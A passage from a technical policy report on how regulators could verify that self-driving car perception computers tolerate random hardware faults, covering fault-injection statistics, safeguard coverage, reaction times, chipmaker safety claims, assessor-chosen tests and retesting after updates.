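A manufacturer that injected only memory faults would report that its safeguards catch 99.9% of faults. The smallest group of faults accounts for 85% of those missed, enough by itself to exceed the 10 FIT limit for ASIL D.

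Harmless faults can also inflate the measured coverage. Suppose engineers inject 1,000 faults, of which 900 are harmless, and the safeguards catch 60 of the other 100. The car then behaves safely in 960 of 1,000 trials, but the coverage is 60%, not 96%. Ranger's results show a smaller gap. With Ranger, 99.56% of the faults injected into the classifiers caused no silent error, but Ranger prevented only 97% of the errors that would otherwise have occurred.

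The campaigns have to be large because only dangerous faults count. By the 3/*n* rule, showing at least 99% coverage requires a safeguard to catch all of about 300 dangerous faults of each kind. If 1.5% of flipped weights are dangerous, testers need to inject about 20,000 flips to get 300 dangerous ones.

A safeguard that corrects errors without reporting them can hide a permanent fault. If a circuit line is stuck and Ranger cuts off the same value in every frame, the car may drive for months with the fault unrepaired. The software should log each correction so that the car can request a repair before a second fault occurs.

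### Why a coverage figure may not transfer

The studies above show how much the same method can vary:

| What changed | Effect on the safeguard |
|---|---|
| Steering network: Comma.ai to Dave | Ranger prevented 64% of silent errors instead of 98% |
| Location of the fault in LBC: layer 30 to layer 37 | With Ranger, the accident rate was 100% instead of zero |
| Detector: DINO-DETR to Lite-DETR | Global Clipper worked less well, and the researchers had to change it |
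| Number format: floating or fixed point to 8-bit integers | Range limits brought almost no benefit |

For Lite-DETR, a closely related detector, Syed and colleagues kept Global Clipper on the activation layers but used Ranger-style limits in the attention blocks. This reduced faulty detections caused by activation faults from 4.5% to 0.5%. The coverage figure for one detector did not apply to the other.

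The limits also depend on the images used to set them. For ResNet-50, Geissler and colleagues found upper limits of up to 45 with everyday photographs but only up to 19 with traffic-camera pictures. A corrupted value of 30 could therefore fall within the limits set with photographs but exceed those set with traffic-camera pictures. Schmedding and colleagues set LBC's limits in cloudy weather, and these still helped in rain and at sunset. A carmaker should still check that snow or a low sun does not push normal values over the limits.

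Bires and colleagues stress that the effect of a bit flip depends on the value it hits, so retraining can also change the safeguards' coverage. Manufacturers should therefore repeat at least a small fault-injection campaign after each major update, using the approved chip and number format.

### Detection and reaction at motorway speed

Even if a safeguard detects every fault, the car may react too late, so detection and reaction together must fit within the fault-tolerant time interval.

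Suppose a car is travelling at 120 km/h, or 33.3 metres per second, and its cameras can first recognise a stationary queue of traffic 150 metres ahead. At that moment, a bit flips in one of the network's weights and the network fails to report the queue. The car needs 69 metres to stop under hard braking at 8 m/s², which leaves 81 metres, or 2.4 seconds, before it must start to brake.

The table compares two safeguards, with assumed times for each step:

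| Step | Three computers that vote | Weights rechecked every second |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the fault, at worst | 0.15 s (three frames) | 1.0 s |
| Restore a correct object list | 0.10 s | 0.50 s (reload the weights) |
| Build up full braking force | 0.30 s | 0.30 s |
| Total | 0.55 s | 1.80 s |
| Distance travelled | 18 m | 60 m |

Both safeguards are fast enough on a dry road. On a wet road, the car can brake at only 5 m/s² and needs 111 metres to stop. That leaves 1.2 seconds to spare, so the weight check is too slow.

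A steering fault leaves even less time. If the car has 0.9 metres between its side and the lane marking, and the fault pushes it sideways at 2 m/s², it crosses the line after 0.95 seconds. Because the car must lose its sideways speed before it reaches the line, a correction at the same 2 m/s² must start within 0.67 seconds. Including 0.1 seconds for the steering to respond, the three computers take 0.35 seconds, which is fast enough, but the weight check takes 1.6. The same safeguard can therefore count towards coverage for one safety goal and not for another.

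Braking at a gentler 4 m/s², the car also needs 8.3 seconds and 139 metres to stop from 120 km/h. Its backup must detect the road and any traffic to be avoided throughout the stop, so that the car can carry out the minimal risk manoeuvre that the approval rules require.

### Common-cause failures

Redundant computers help only if one event does not disable them all. Common causes include:

- **Power:** a voltage dip can disturb two chips on the same supply at the same moment. Separate supplies reduce this risk, as long as they do not depend on the same cable or battery.
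- **Clock:** a glitch in a shared timing signal can cause identical errors in both cores of a lockstep pair. Running one core a few cycles later makes it more likely that their outputs differ.
- **Heat:** two chips under one failed cooling fan may overheat together.
- **Software and data:** two computers that load the same corrupted file of weights will agree on the same wrong answer. So will two computers that receive pictures from the same broken camera.

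To reveal these problems, testers have to lower the shared voltage, disturb the clock or block the cooling while both computers are running, and then check whether the car still detects that something is wrong. Flipping one bit in one computer cannot reveal any of these problems.

Comparing the outputs of two identical networks reveals a random fault that affects only one of them, but not the design errors they share, such as a failure to recognise a cyclist in deep shadow. If both networks run on the same type of chip with the same software settings, the comparison can be exact, and any difference indicates a fault. Geissler and colleagues found that even the number of infinities and invalid values differed slightly between ordinary processors and graphics processors, and between different batch sizes.

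Comparing two different networks can reveal some of the design errors in each, but their outputs often differ slightly even when both computers are working correctly. The comparison has to tolerate small differences, so it may miss a hardware fault that shifts a pedestrian's detected position by half a metre. A car might therefore use identical computers to catch hardware faults and a separate radar or lidar channel to catch errors that both cameras or both networks share.

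### What chipmakers claim

Chipmakers publish safety ratings, but an outsider can check only part of the evidence for them. Many driverless-car developers, for example, use Nvidia's chips. In a February 2026 brief on its IGX Thor robotics platform, Nvidia says that the Thor chip's development process complies with ISO 26262 up to ASIL D, but that the chip meets the requirements for random hardware failures only at ASIL B. The ASIL B rating is the relevant one for a bit flip or a worn-out circuit. At that level, the standard's target allows up to 10% of faults to violate a safety goal on their own, compared with 1% at ASIL D.

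The earlier Orin chip has the same pair of ratings, according to Nvidia's *Driving Toward a Safer Future* (2023). Nvidia reported that its still older Xavier chip met ASIL C for random hardware faults. These ratings depend on the assumed use and on which safeguards Nvidia counted, so they don't prove that newer chips are less safe. They do mean that a carmaker with an ASIL D safety goal has to add safeguards outside the chip, such as a second computer.

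| Claim about Thor | What an outsider can check | What requires confidential evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ASIL B for random hardware failures | That the brief states this rating | Failure rates, coverage figures and the assumptions behind them |
| Error correction in main memory | Whether the chip reports corrected errors in a beam test | How the correction circuit itself can fail |
| A "safety island" of separate monitoring processors with their own power rail and clocks | Whether it keeps working when testers disturb the main supply | Hidden connections inside the chip |
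| Built-in self-tests | How long they take and when they run | The share of possible circuit faults that they detect |

The brief gives no failure rates or coverage percentages. The supporting documents it lists are a safety manual, an analysis of failure modes and their coverage, and an inspection report by the testing company TÜV Rheinland. An approval authority should ask for all three. It should also check that they cover the chip version in the car, because the brief describes a platform for robots.

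Some safety claims are weaker than they sound. In a developer document, Nvidia calls its car operating system "safety certifiable", which doesn't mean that anyone has certified it. In 2023, Nvidia said that its Orin circuit board was "deemed to meet" ASIL D requirements after a concept assessment. That assessment covers only the design concept, so an authority would still need results from the finished board.

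Nvidia also runs an inspection laboratory that checks how other companies integrate its products. The US accreditation body ANAB has accredited it, according to Nvidia's safety report, and its inspections cover ISO 26262 and the AI standard ISO/PAS 8800. Accreditation is evidence of competence, but Nvidia owns the laboratory and makes the chips it inspects. According to the IGX brief, customers should take the laboratory's report to a technical service or certification agency for final certification.

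Even complete documents from Nvidia would not establish the coverage of the whole car, because that also depends on the carmaker's network. An independent laboratory could test the chip and the carmaker's network together on a development kit. It would run the network with its safeguards switched on while injecting faults at the instruction level or exposing the chip to a neutron beam.

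## The evidence file, claim by claim

An approval authority could ask a manufacturer to support eight claims about hardware faults, from the failure rates of its chips to the records of its cars in service. Existing rules and standards touch on all eight, but they leave out most of the numbers, including how many faults to test, how much uncertainty to accept, and how quickly the car must detect a fault.

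In the worked example below, the best estimate of the hazard rate is far below ISO 26262's strictest limit, but the top of the range is more than 200 times the bottom. About half of this uncertainty comes from not knowing how often a fault dangerously changes what the car perceives.

### Eight claims

In the table, R marks evidence or tests that researchers have used or proposed, and I marks inferences that go beyond current rules and published studies.

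| Claim | Evidence | Acceptance test | Already required | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fault rates are justified | Beam tests, stress tests and returned parts for the same chip (R) | The calculation uses the upper 95% limit, not the best estimate (I) | ISO 26262 expects a failure-rate calculation | A failure rate or confidence level in the approval rules |
| The injected faults represent real ones | The same network tested in software and at circuit level or in a beam (R) | The dangerous shares agree within a factor set in advance (I) | The EU requires simulations to correlate with physical tests | Any mention of simulated bit flips |
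| The sampling supports the stated confidence | Fault list, selection probabilities, number of faults and scenes (R) | The assessor recalculates the interval from the raw log (I) | The EU application form has an entry for uncertainty | A maximum uncertainty |
| The manufacturer looked for dangerous driving outcomes | Random faults and a targeted search in closed-loop tests (R) | The random sample meets the limit, and the manufacturer resolves every hazard found (I) | The EU requires failure scenarios | The number and kind of faults |
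| The safeguards have measured coverage | Dangerous faults repeated with safeguards on, weighted by rate (R) | The lower 95% limit matches the coverage claimed (I) | ISO 26262 recommends fault injection | A minimum number of faults |
| The car reaches a safe state in time | Times from fault to detection, correction and standstill (R) | The slowest run fits within the time available (I) | The EU and UN require a safe stop | A time limit for detection |
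| The results hold after changes | A new fault sample on the new version (I) | Dangerous outcomes do not clearly increase (I) | The EU requires version numbers and an update process | A list of fault tests to repeat |
| Service records match the predictions | Logs of detected and corrected faults, and examination of returned boards (I) | The count falls within the predicted range (I) | The EU requires records of failures | A comparison with the predicted rate |

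An authority could close some of these gaps without new legislation. The form in the European Commission's regulation has an entry headed "Uncertainty of the results", which a manufacturer could fill with a 95% confidence interval or with one vague sentence. The authority could insist on the interval and on the number of different faults and scenes.

The second claim is harder to check. UN News (2026) reports that the new UN rules require test environments, including virtual ones, to meet strict credibility criteria. But a simulator can reproduce traffic accurately and still inject unrealistic faults. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), whose members make most of the vehicles sold in the United States, complained that the draft covered the qualifications of individual simulation staff. Well-qualified staff can also inject the wrong faults, so comparing the simulation with the real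 chip provides better evidence than staff qualifications.

### How soon is soon enough?

For the sixth claim, the EU regulation contains a useful benchmark, although it concerns healthy cars. When another road user cuts in at a closing speed of 60 km/h, the car must avoid a collision if more than 1.64 seconds remain before impact. The calculation allows 0.1 seconds to start braking and 0.3 seconds to reach a deceleration of 6 m/s²:

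16.7 / (2 × 6) + 0.1 + 0.3/2 = 1.64 seconds.

This leaves no time to deal with a fault. If three voting computers need an extra 0.25 seconds to detect a fault and restore the object list, the car needs about 4 more metres to stop and hits the other road user at roughly 25 km/h. With a safeguard that takes 1.5 seconds, the car would hardly brake before the impact.

The regulation treats traffic scenarios and failure scenarios separately, so the authority would have to decide whether a car with a fault must also meet this limit. Requiring the car to avoid every collision seems too strict for a brief fault, which will rarely coincide with a cut-in. But a car with a lasting fault may encounter many cut-ins before the fault is corrected. The authority could therefore accept a lower-speed collision during a brief fault but require the car to detect a lasting fault within a fixed time.

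### Checking the predictions on the road

Suppose a manufacturer predicts that its safeguards will report 1,000 FIT of faults per car. A fleet of 10,000 robotaxis, each driving ten hours a day, runs for 36.5 million hours a year and should report about 37 faults. If the prediction is right, the number should fall between about 25 and 49 in 95% of years. A count of 70 would suggest that the true rate is nearly twice the prediction. If the safeguards catch the same share of faults as before, the rate of silent faults has probably nearly doubled too.

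A very low count also needs an explanation. The hardware may be better than expected, or the safeguards may have stopped reporting. To tell which, the manufacturer could inject a few harmless test faults into parked cars and check that each one appears in the log.

The event recorder that the EU requires is poorly suited to recording corrected errors. The regulation recommends space for 2,500 time-stamped entries, enough for about six months, and new entries overwrite the oldest once that space is full. If a defective memory cell caused a corrected error in every frame, at 20 frames a second, and the recorder logged each one, it would overwrite all its older records in about two minutes. Corrected errors therefore need a separate counter.

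According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed a recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet and measurable criteria for classifying incidents in October 2026. Clear criteria would make incident counts from different manufacturers easier to compare. But criteria based on the car's own reports would miss faults the car doesn't detect.

Near misses might help reveal such faults. The Commission has also presented research, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, on indicators such as following distance. The study tested the indicators on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Following distance scored 0.883 on a standard measure of how well an indicator separates crashes from normal driving, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The study did not concern hardware faults, but a manufacturer could compare each car's near misses with its own past record. If a car suddenly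 has many more near misses than before, on the same routes and with the same software, its computer is worth examining.

### From raw faults to hazards

The first five claims provide the numbers for a single calculation:

hazard rate = raw fault rate × share that escapes hardware protection × share that dangerously changes perception × share that leads to a hazard.

The following example uses an invented vision computer. Its raw fault rate, its hardware protection and the uncertainty ranges are assumptions.

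| Factor | Central estimate | 95% range | Share of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw fault rate | 1,000 FIT | 500 to 2,000 FIT | 6% |
| Escapes hardware protection | 9.5% | 3% to 30% | 18% |
| Dangerously changes perception | 0.7% | 0.1% to 5% | 51% |
| Leads to a hazard | 20% | 5% to 80% | 25% |
| **Hazard rate** | **0.13 FIT** | **0.009 to 2.1 FIT** | |

The 0.7% is the product of two figures from Geissler and colleagues. In the image classifier ResNet-50, a random bit flip in one of the weights changed a correct answer in 1.8% of cases. In their traffic-camera test, less than 41% of such changes made a road user seem less vulnerable than it was. For faults in intermediate results, the corresponding figures are 1.3% and 78%, which give 1.0%. The range is wide because a classifier is a poor substitute for a driving network, and because the two figures in each product come from different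 sets of pictures.

The last factor is also uncertain. In the openpilot tests, well-chosen faults often caused hazards and random ones rarely did, but many of the random faults probably had little effect on perception.

To combine the ranges, let *f* be the upper end of each range divided by its central estimate. If the four errors are independent and their logarithms follow a bell curve, the overall factor *F* is given by

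ln *F* = √[(ln 2)² + (ln 3.2)² + (ln 7.1)² + (ln 4)²] ≈ 2.75,

so *F* is about 16. The 95% range therefore runs from one-sixteenth of the central estimate to 16 times that estimate.

Multiplying the four upper ends instead gives 24 FIT. This is too pessimistic if the errors are independent, since all four would have to be near their upper limits at once. But the errors may well be related. For instance, if the test scenes contain too few pedestrians at dusk, the third and fourth factors will both be too low. If these two errors always moved together, the upper end would rise from 2.1 to 4.9 FIT.

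The calculation can also guide spending on further tests. Even a perfect measurement of the raw fault rate would lower the upper end only from 2.1 to 1.9 FIT. Measuring the third factor, the share of faults with dangerous outcomes, to within a multiple of 1.5 would lower it to about 1.0 FIT, if the central estimate stayed the same. That would require observing about 23 dangerous outcomes, which would mean injecting some 3,300 randomly chosen faults if the true share is 0.7%. A manufacturer that already has a reasonable beam test should therefore fund fault injection with its own network next.

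### Comparing the result with a limit

The hazard rate of 0.13 FIT is not directly comparable with the ISO 26262 limit of 10 FIT. Its last factor partly reflects how often traffic puts the car in a situation where the error matters, and the ASIL already accounts for that frequency. Without the last factor, the rate is 0.67 FIT, with a range of 0.06 to 7.2. At the upper end, less than 3 FIT of the limit would remain for the camera, the power supply, the brakes and everything else that could violate the same safety goal.

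The result is not directly comparable with the EU's indicative criterion of 10^(−7) deaths per hour either. A hazard may end without a collision, a collision may injure nobody, and one collision with a bus may kill several people. The EU figure also covers deaths from all causes, while this calculation covers only random faults in one computer and leaves out chips that were already defective when the car was sold.

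The manufacturer can compare the hazard rate with the permitted death rate once it has estimated the number of deaths per hazard. If it assigns 1% of the permitted deaths to this computer, the limit is 10^(−9) deaths per hour. At the upper end of 2.1 × 10^(−9) hazards per hour, the computer would stay within that limit if there were fewer than about one death for every two hazards. The manufacturer could probably show this for city traffic, but it would need crash data.

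### Faults chosen by the assessor

If the manufacturer chooses all the faults, it can tune the safeguards to catch those particular ones. The EU regulation already gives an authority a way round this. The authority or its technical service, the testing body it appoints, may test any of the vehicle requirements, and the authority must request tests of specific points that arise from its assessment. The regulation doesn't describe how to choose faults, but a fair procedure could work as follows:

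1. The manufacturer freezes the software and gives the assessor its checksum, along with a list of possible faults and their estimated rates.
2. The assessor picks a seed, a number that makes a random generator produce the same list of faults every time.
3. The manufacturer injects these faults and logs the location and time of each one, the scene, the software version, the outcome and the time to detection.
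4. The assessor picks some entries at random and watches the manufacturer repeat them, or has an independent laboratory do so.
5. The assessor adds a few faults that look especially dangerous and reports these results separately.

The order of the first two steps matters. Suppose 1% of faults are dangerous and, to pass, the manufacturer must inject 300 faults without a dangerous outcome. It has about a 5% chance of passing by luck. If it could secretly try 20 random seeds and submit the best result, that chance would rise to about 63%.

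Repeating a small part of the log is enough to catch widespread mistakes. If 1% of the entries are wrong, 300 randomly chosen repeats have a 95% chance of revealing at least one. The assessor should draw most repeats from faults that the manufacturer recorded as harmless, because a mistake in those entries could hide a danger. Driving simulators don't always produce exactly the same drive twice, so the assessor and the manufacturer should agree beforehand on what counts as the same outcome.

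The Alliance for Automotive Innovation warns that third-party or witnessed tests may lack the technical capacity to assess driving systems across complex real-world scenarios. It also argues that no jurisdiction can yet assess safety cases in the depth envisaged in the draft UN rules. It would prefer authorities to audit the manufacturer's tests and results instead of duplicating them.

The shortage of experts is a fair concern, but repeating 300 logged faults takes much less expertise than designing a campaign or judging an entire safety case. It also duplicates only 3% of a 10,000-fault campaign. An audit alone can show that the manufacturer followed its procedure, but not that a particular fault has the recorded effect.

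The Alliance also wants manufacturers to be allowed to use internal reviewers who are organisationally separate from the developers, as ISO 26262 permits. This seems reasonable for reviewing the safety argument, since insiders understand the design best. An outside laboratory is the better choice for the repeated tests because it has less reason to overlook an unfavourable result.

### Retesting after an update

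Perception software may change every few weeks, but the EU's certificate for a manufacturer's safety management system can remain valid for three years. A manufacturer that updates its software monthly could release 36 versions under one certificate. The regulation requires version identification, an effective update process and periodic independent internal audits, for example every two years, but none of these shows whether the latest version still tolerates a flipped bit.

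In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed that manufacturers instead have an "AI Management System" covering data, model development, validation, change control and monitoring. According to GlobalAutoRegs, this would avoid AI test procedures for individual products and re-approval of model updates. The Alliance fears that documentation could freeze specifications and slow the development of systems that improve continuously. It also asks that small changes to a system's permitted operating conditions not require full recertification.

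Re-approving every update would indeed be excessive. The authority could instead approve a retesting procedure once, let the manufacturer run it after each update, and step in only if the results get worse. How much to repeat would depend on what changed:

| Change | What it can affect | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger display or other unrelated software | Probably nothing in perception | Check that the network and its safeguards are identical and run as before |
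| Retrained weights | Which bits matter, and the limits on intermediate values | A random fault sample, the safeguard tests and some closed-loop tests |
| New network design or number format | How errors spread, and the safeguards' coverage | The full fault-injection campaign |
| New chip or lower supply voltage | Raw fault rates and types of fault | Beam or circuit-level tests, then every later step that depends on them |
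| New camera or camera position | Images, and the camera's own faults | Camera fault tests and the affected driving scenes |

The EU regulation already requires manufacturers to notify the authority of changes to sensors or their installation, and these changes are subject to further assessment. When a manufacturer seeks a new approval after a hardware change, the authority should avoid duplicating tests where possible. A table like this would help the manufacturer and the authority agree on which tests are duplicates.

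The computing needed to test retrained weights looks manageable. At the speed of the Turin experiments, injecting 3,300 faults into a small network would take about six hours on one GPU. If a large perception network took 100 times as long, 100 GPUs could finish in about six hours. The closed-loop stage of the TIARA study took 33 hours of computing. Beam tests and track tests are much more expensive, but a manufacturer would seldom need to repeat them for a software update.

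The number of dangerous outcomes can differ between versions by chance. If 23 of 3,300 faults have dangerous outcomes in the approved version and 42 do in the new one, there is only about a 1% chance of such a large increase if the two versions are equally vulnerable. An increase from 23 to 30 could easily be due to chance. A series of small increases could therefore go unnoticed if the manufacturer compares each version only with its predecessor, so it should also compare each one with the approved version.

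### Should rules prescribe methods?

Many in the industry, including the Alliance, want rules to define the result and leave the method to the manufacturer. AAMVA (2026), the association of North American motor vehicle administrators, also prefers performance-based requirements to prescriptive ones. They have a good argument, since a rule that required one particular fault-injection tool would soon be out of date and might suit one type of chip better than another.

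However, a short test is not enough to measure a rate of one dangerous failure per hundred million hours. The Alliance itself quotes NHTSA's statement that the data, methods and metrics for performance standards "do not yet exist". It also complains that the draft UN rules could lead to open-ended testing because they do not define when validation is sufficient. Clear statistical requirements would answer that complaint. An authority could demand a 95% upper confidence limit, a disclosed list of faults and repeatable results, and let the manufacturer choose whether to test with an emulator, a particle beam or a software tool.

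### Could road data replace the tests?

The Alliance wants NHTSA to concentrate on monitoring and enforcement after deployment, with no review beforehand. The UN rules also rely heavily on monitoring cars in service, though neither they nor the Alliance states that road data alone would be enough.

For rare hardware failures, road data accumulate slowly. To show at 95% confidence that the dangerous failure rate is below 10^(−8) per hour, a fleet with no such failure would need

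−ln(0.05) / 10^(−8) ≈ 3 × 10^8 hours.

| Fleet, with each car driving ten hours a day | Time needed without a dangerous failure |
|---|---|
| 1,500 cars | 55 years |
| 10,000 cars | 8 years |
| 100,000 cars | 10 months |

A single dangerous failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 × 10^8 hours. The manufacturer would also have to recognise every dangerous failure, including silent ones on an empty road. If it changed the chip or retrained the network after a year, it could not simply add the earlier hours to the later ones.

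Large fleets can therefore supply strong evidence eventually, but a new model will not have it at first. In the meantime, road data are most useful for checking the rates of faults that safeguards detect, because these faults occur often enough to be counted.

### Should regulators worry about ordinary mistakes first?

Self-driving systems make dangerous mistakes far more often on working hardware than because of hardware faults. In 2026, Waymo recalled its robotaxis because, on faster roads, they might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). In another recall, NHTSA described software that might let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it developed a remedy.

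A regulator with one spare inspector should probably assign that person to problems like these. Work on hardware faults should be proportional to their likely share of the risk, which the example above suggests may be small. But the manufacturer needs to show this with at least a rough calculation that includes an honest upper limit. If even that limit is negligible, further tests are hard to justify.

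An update that changes how the car responds to floods may also change how well it tolerates hardware faults, so manufacturers can't keep the two entirely separate.

### Trade secrets

The Alliance warns that safety cases reveal design choices and validation methods, that safety management records reveal supplier relationships, and that every additional reviewer adds another chance of a leak. It also worries that assessors might judge one company's system by what they learned from a competitor's. It asks for confidentiality agreements, redacted public versions, and disclosure of only the minimum needed for the assessment.

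The EU already lets manufacturers keep their most sensitive analysis on their own premises, where the authority can inspect it. Fault tests could reveal even less, because the assessor can send a seed and receive a list of outcomes without getting a copy of the network's weights. A chipmaker could also show its detailed failure data to the assessor and give the carmaker only the totals it needs, although the carmaker would then have to trust a calculation it could not fully check.

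Complete secrecy would undermine the system, because authorities in other countries may have to accept the approval. The certificate could include the chip and software versions, the number of faults and scenes, the number of dangerous outcomes, the upper limit on the failure rate and the name of the laboratory. These details would tell a competitor little about the design but give another authority enough to ask questions.

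The Alliance's concern about American courts is harder to resolve. It fears that the documents required for approval, combined with broad US disclosure rules for civil lawsuits, would put an unprecedented legal burden on manufacturers. A confidentiality agreement with an assessor would not by itself keep a test log out of court. Lawmakers could restrict the use of such logs as evidence, as the Alliance wants for internal safety analyses, but this could make it harder for an injured person to prove that the manufacturer knew about a dangerous fault.
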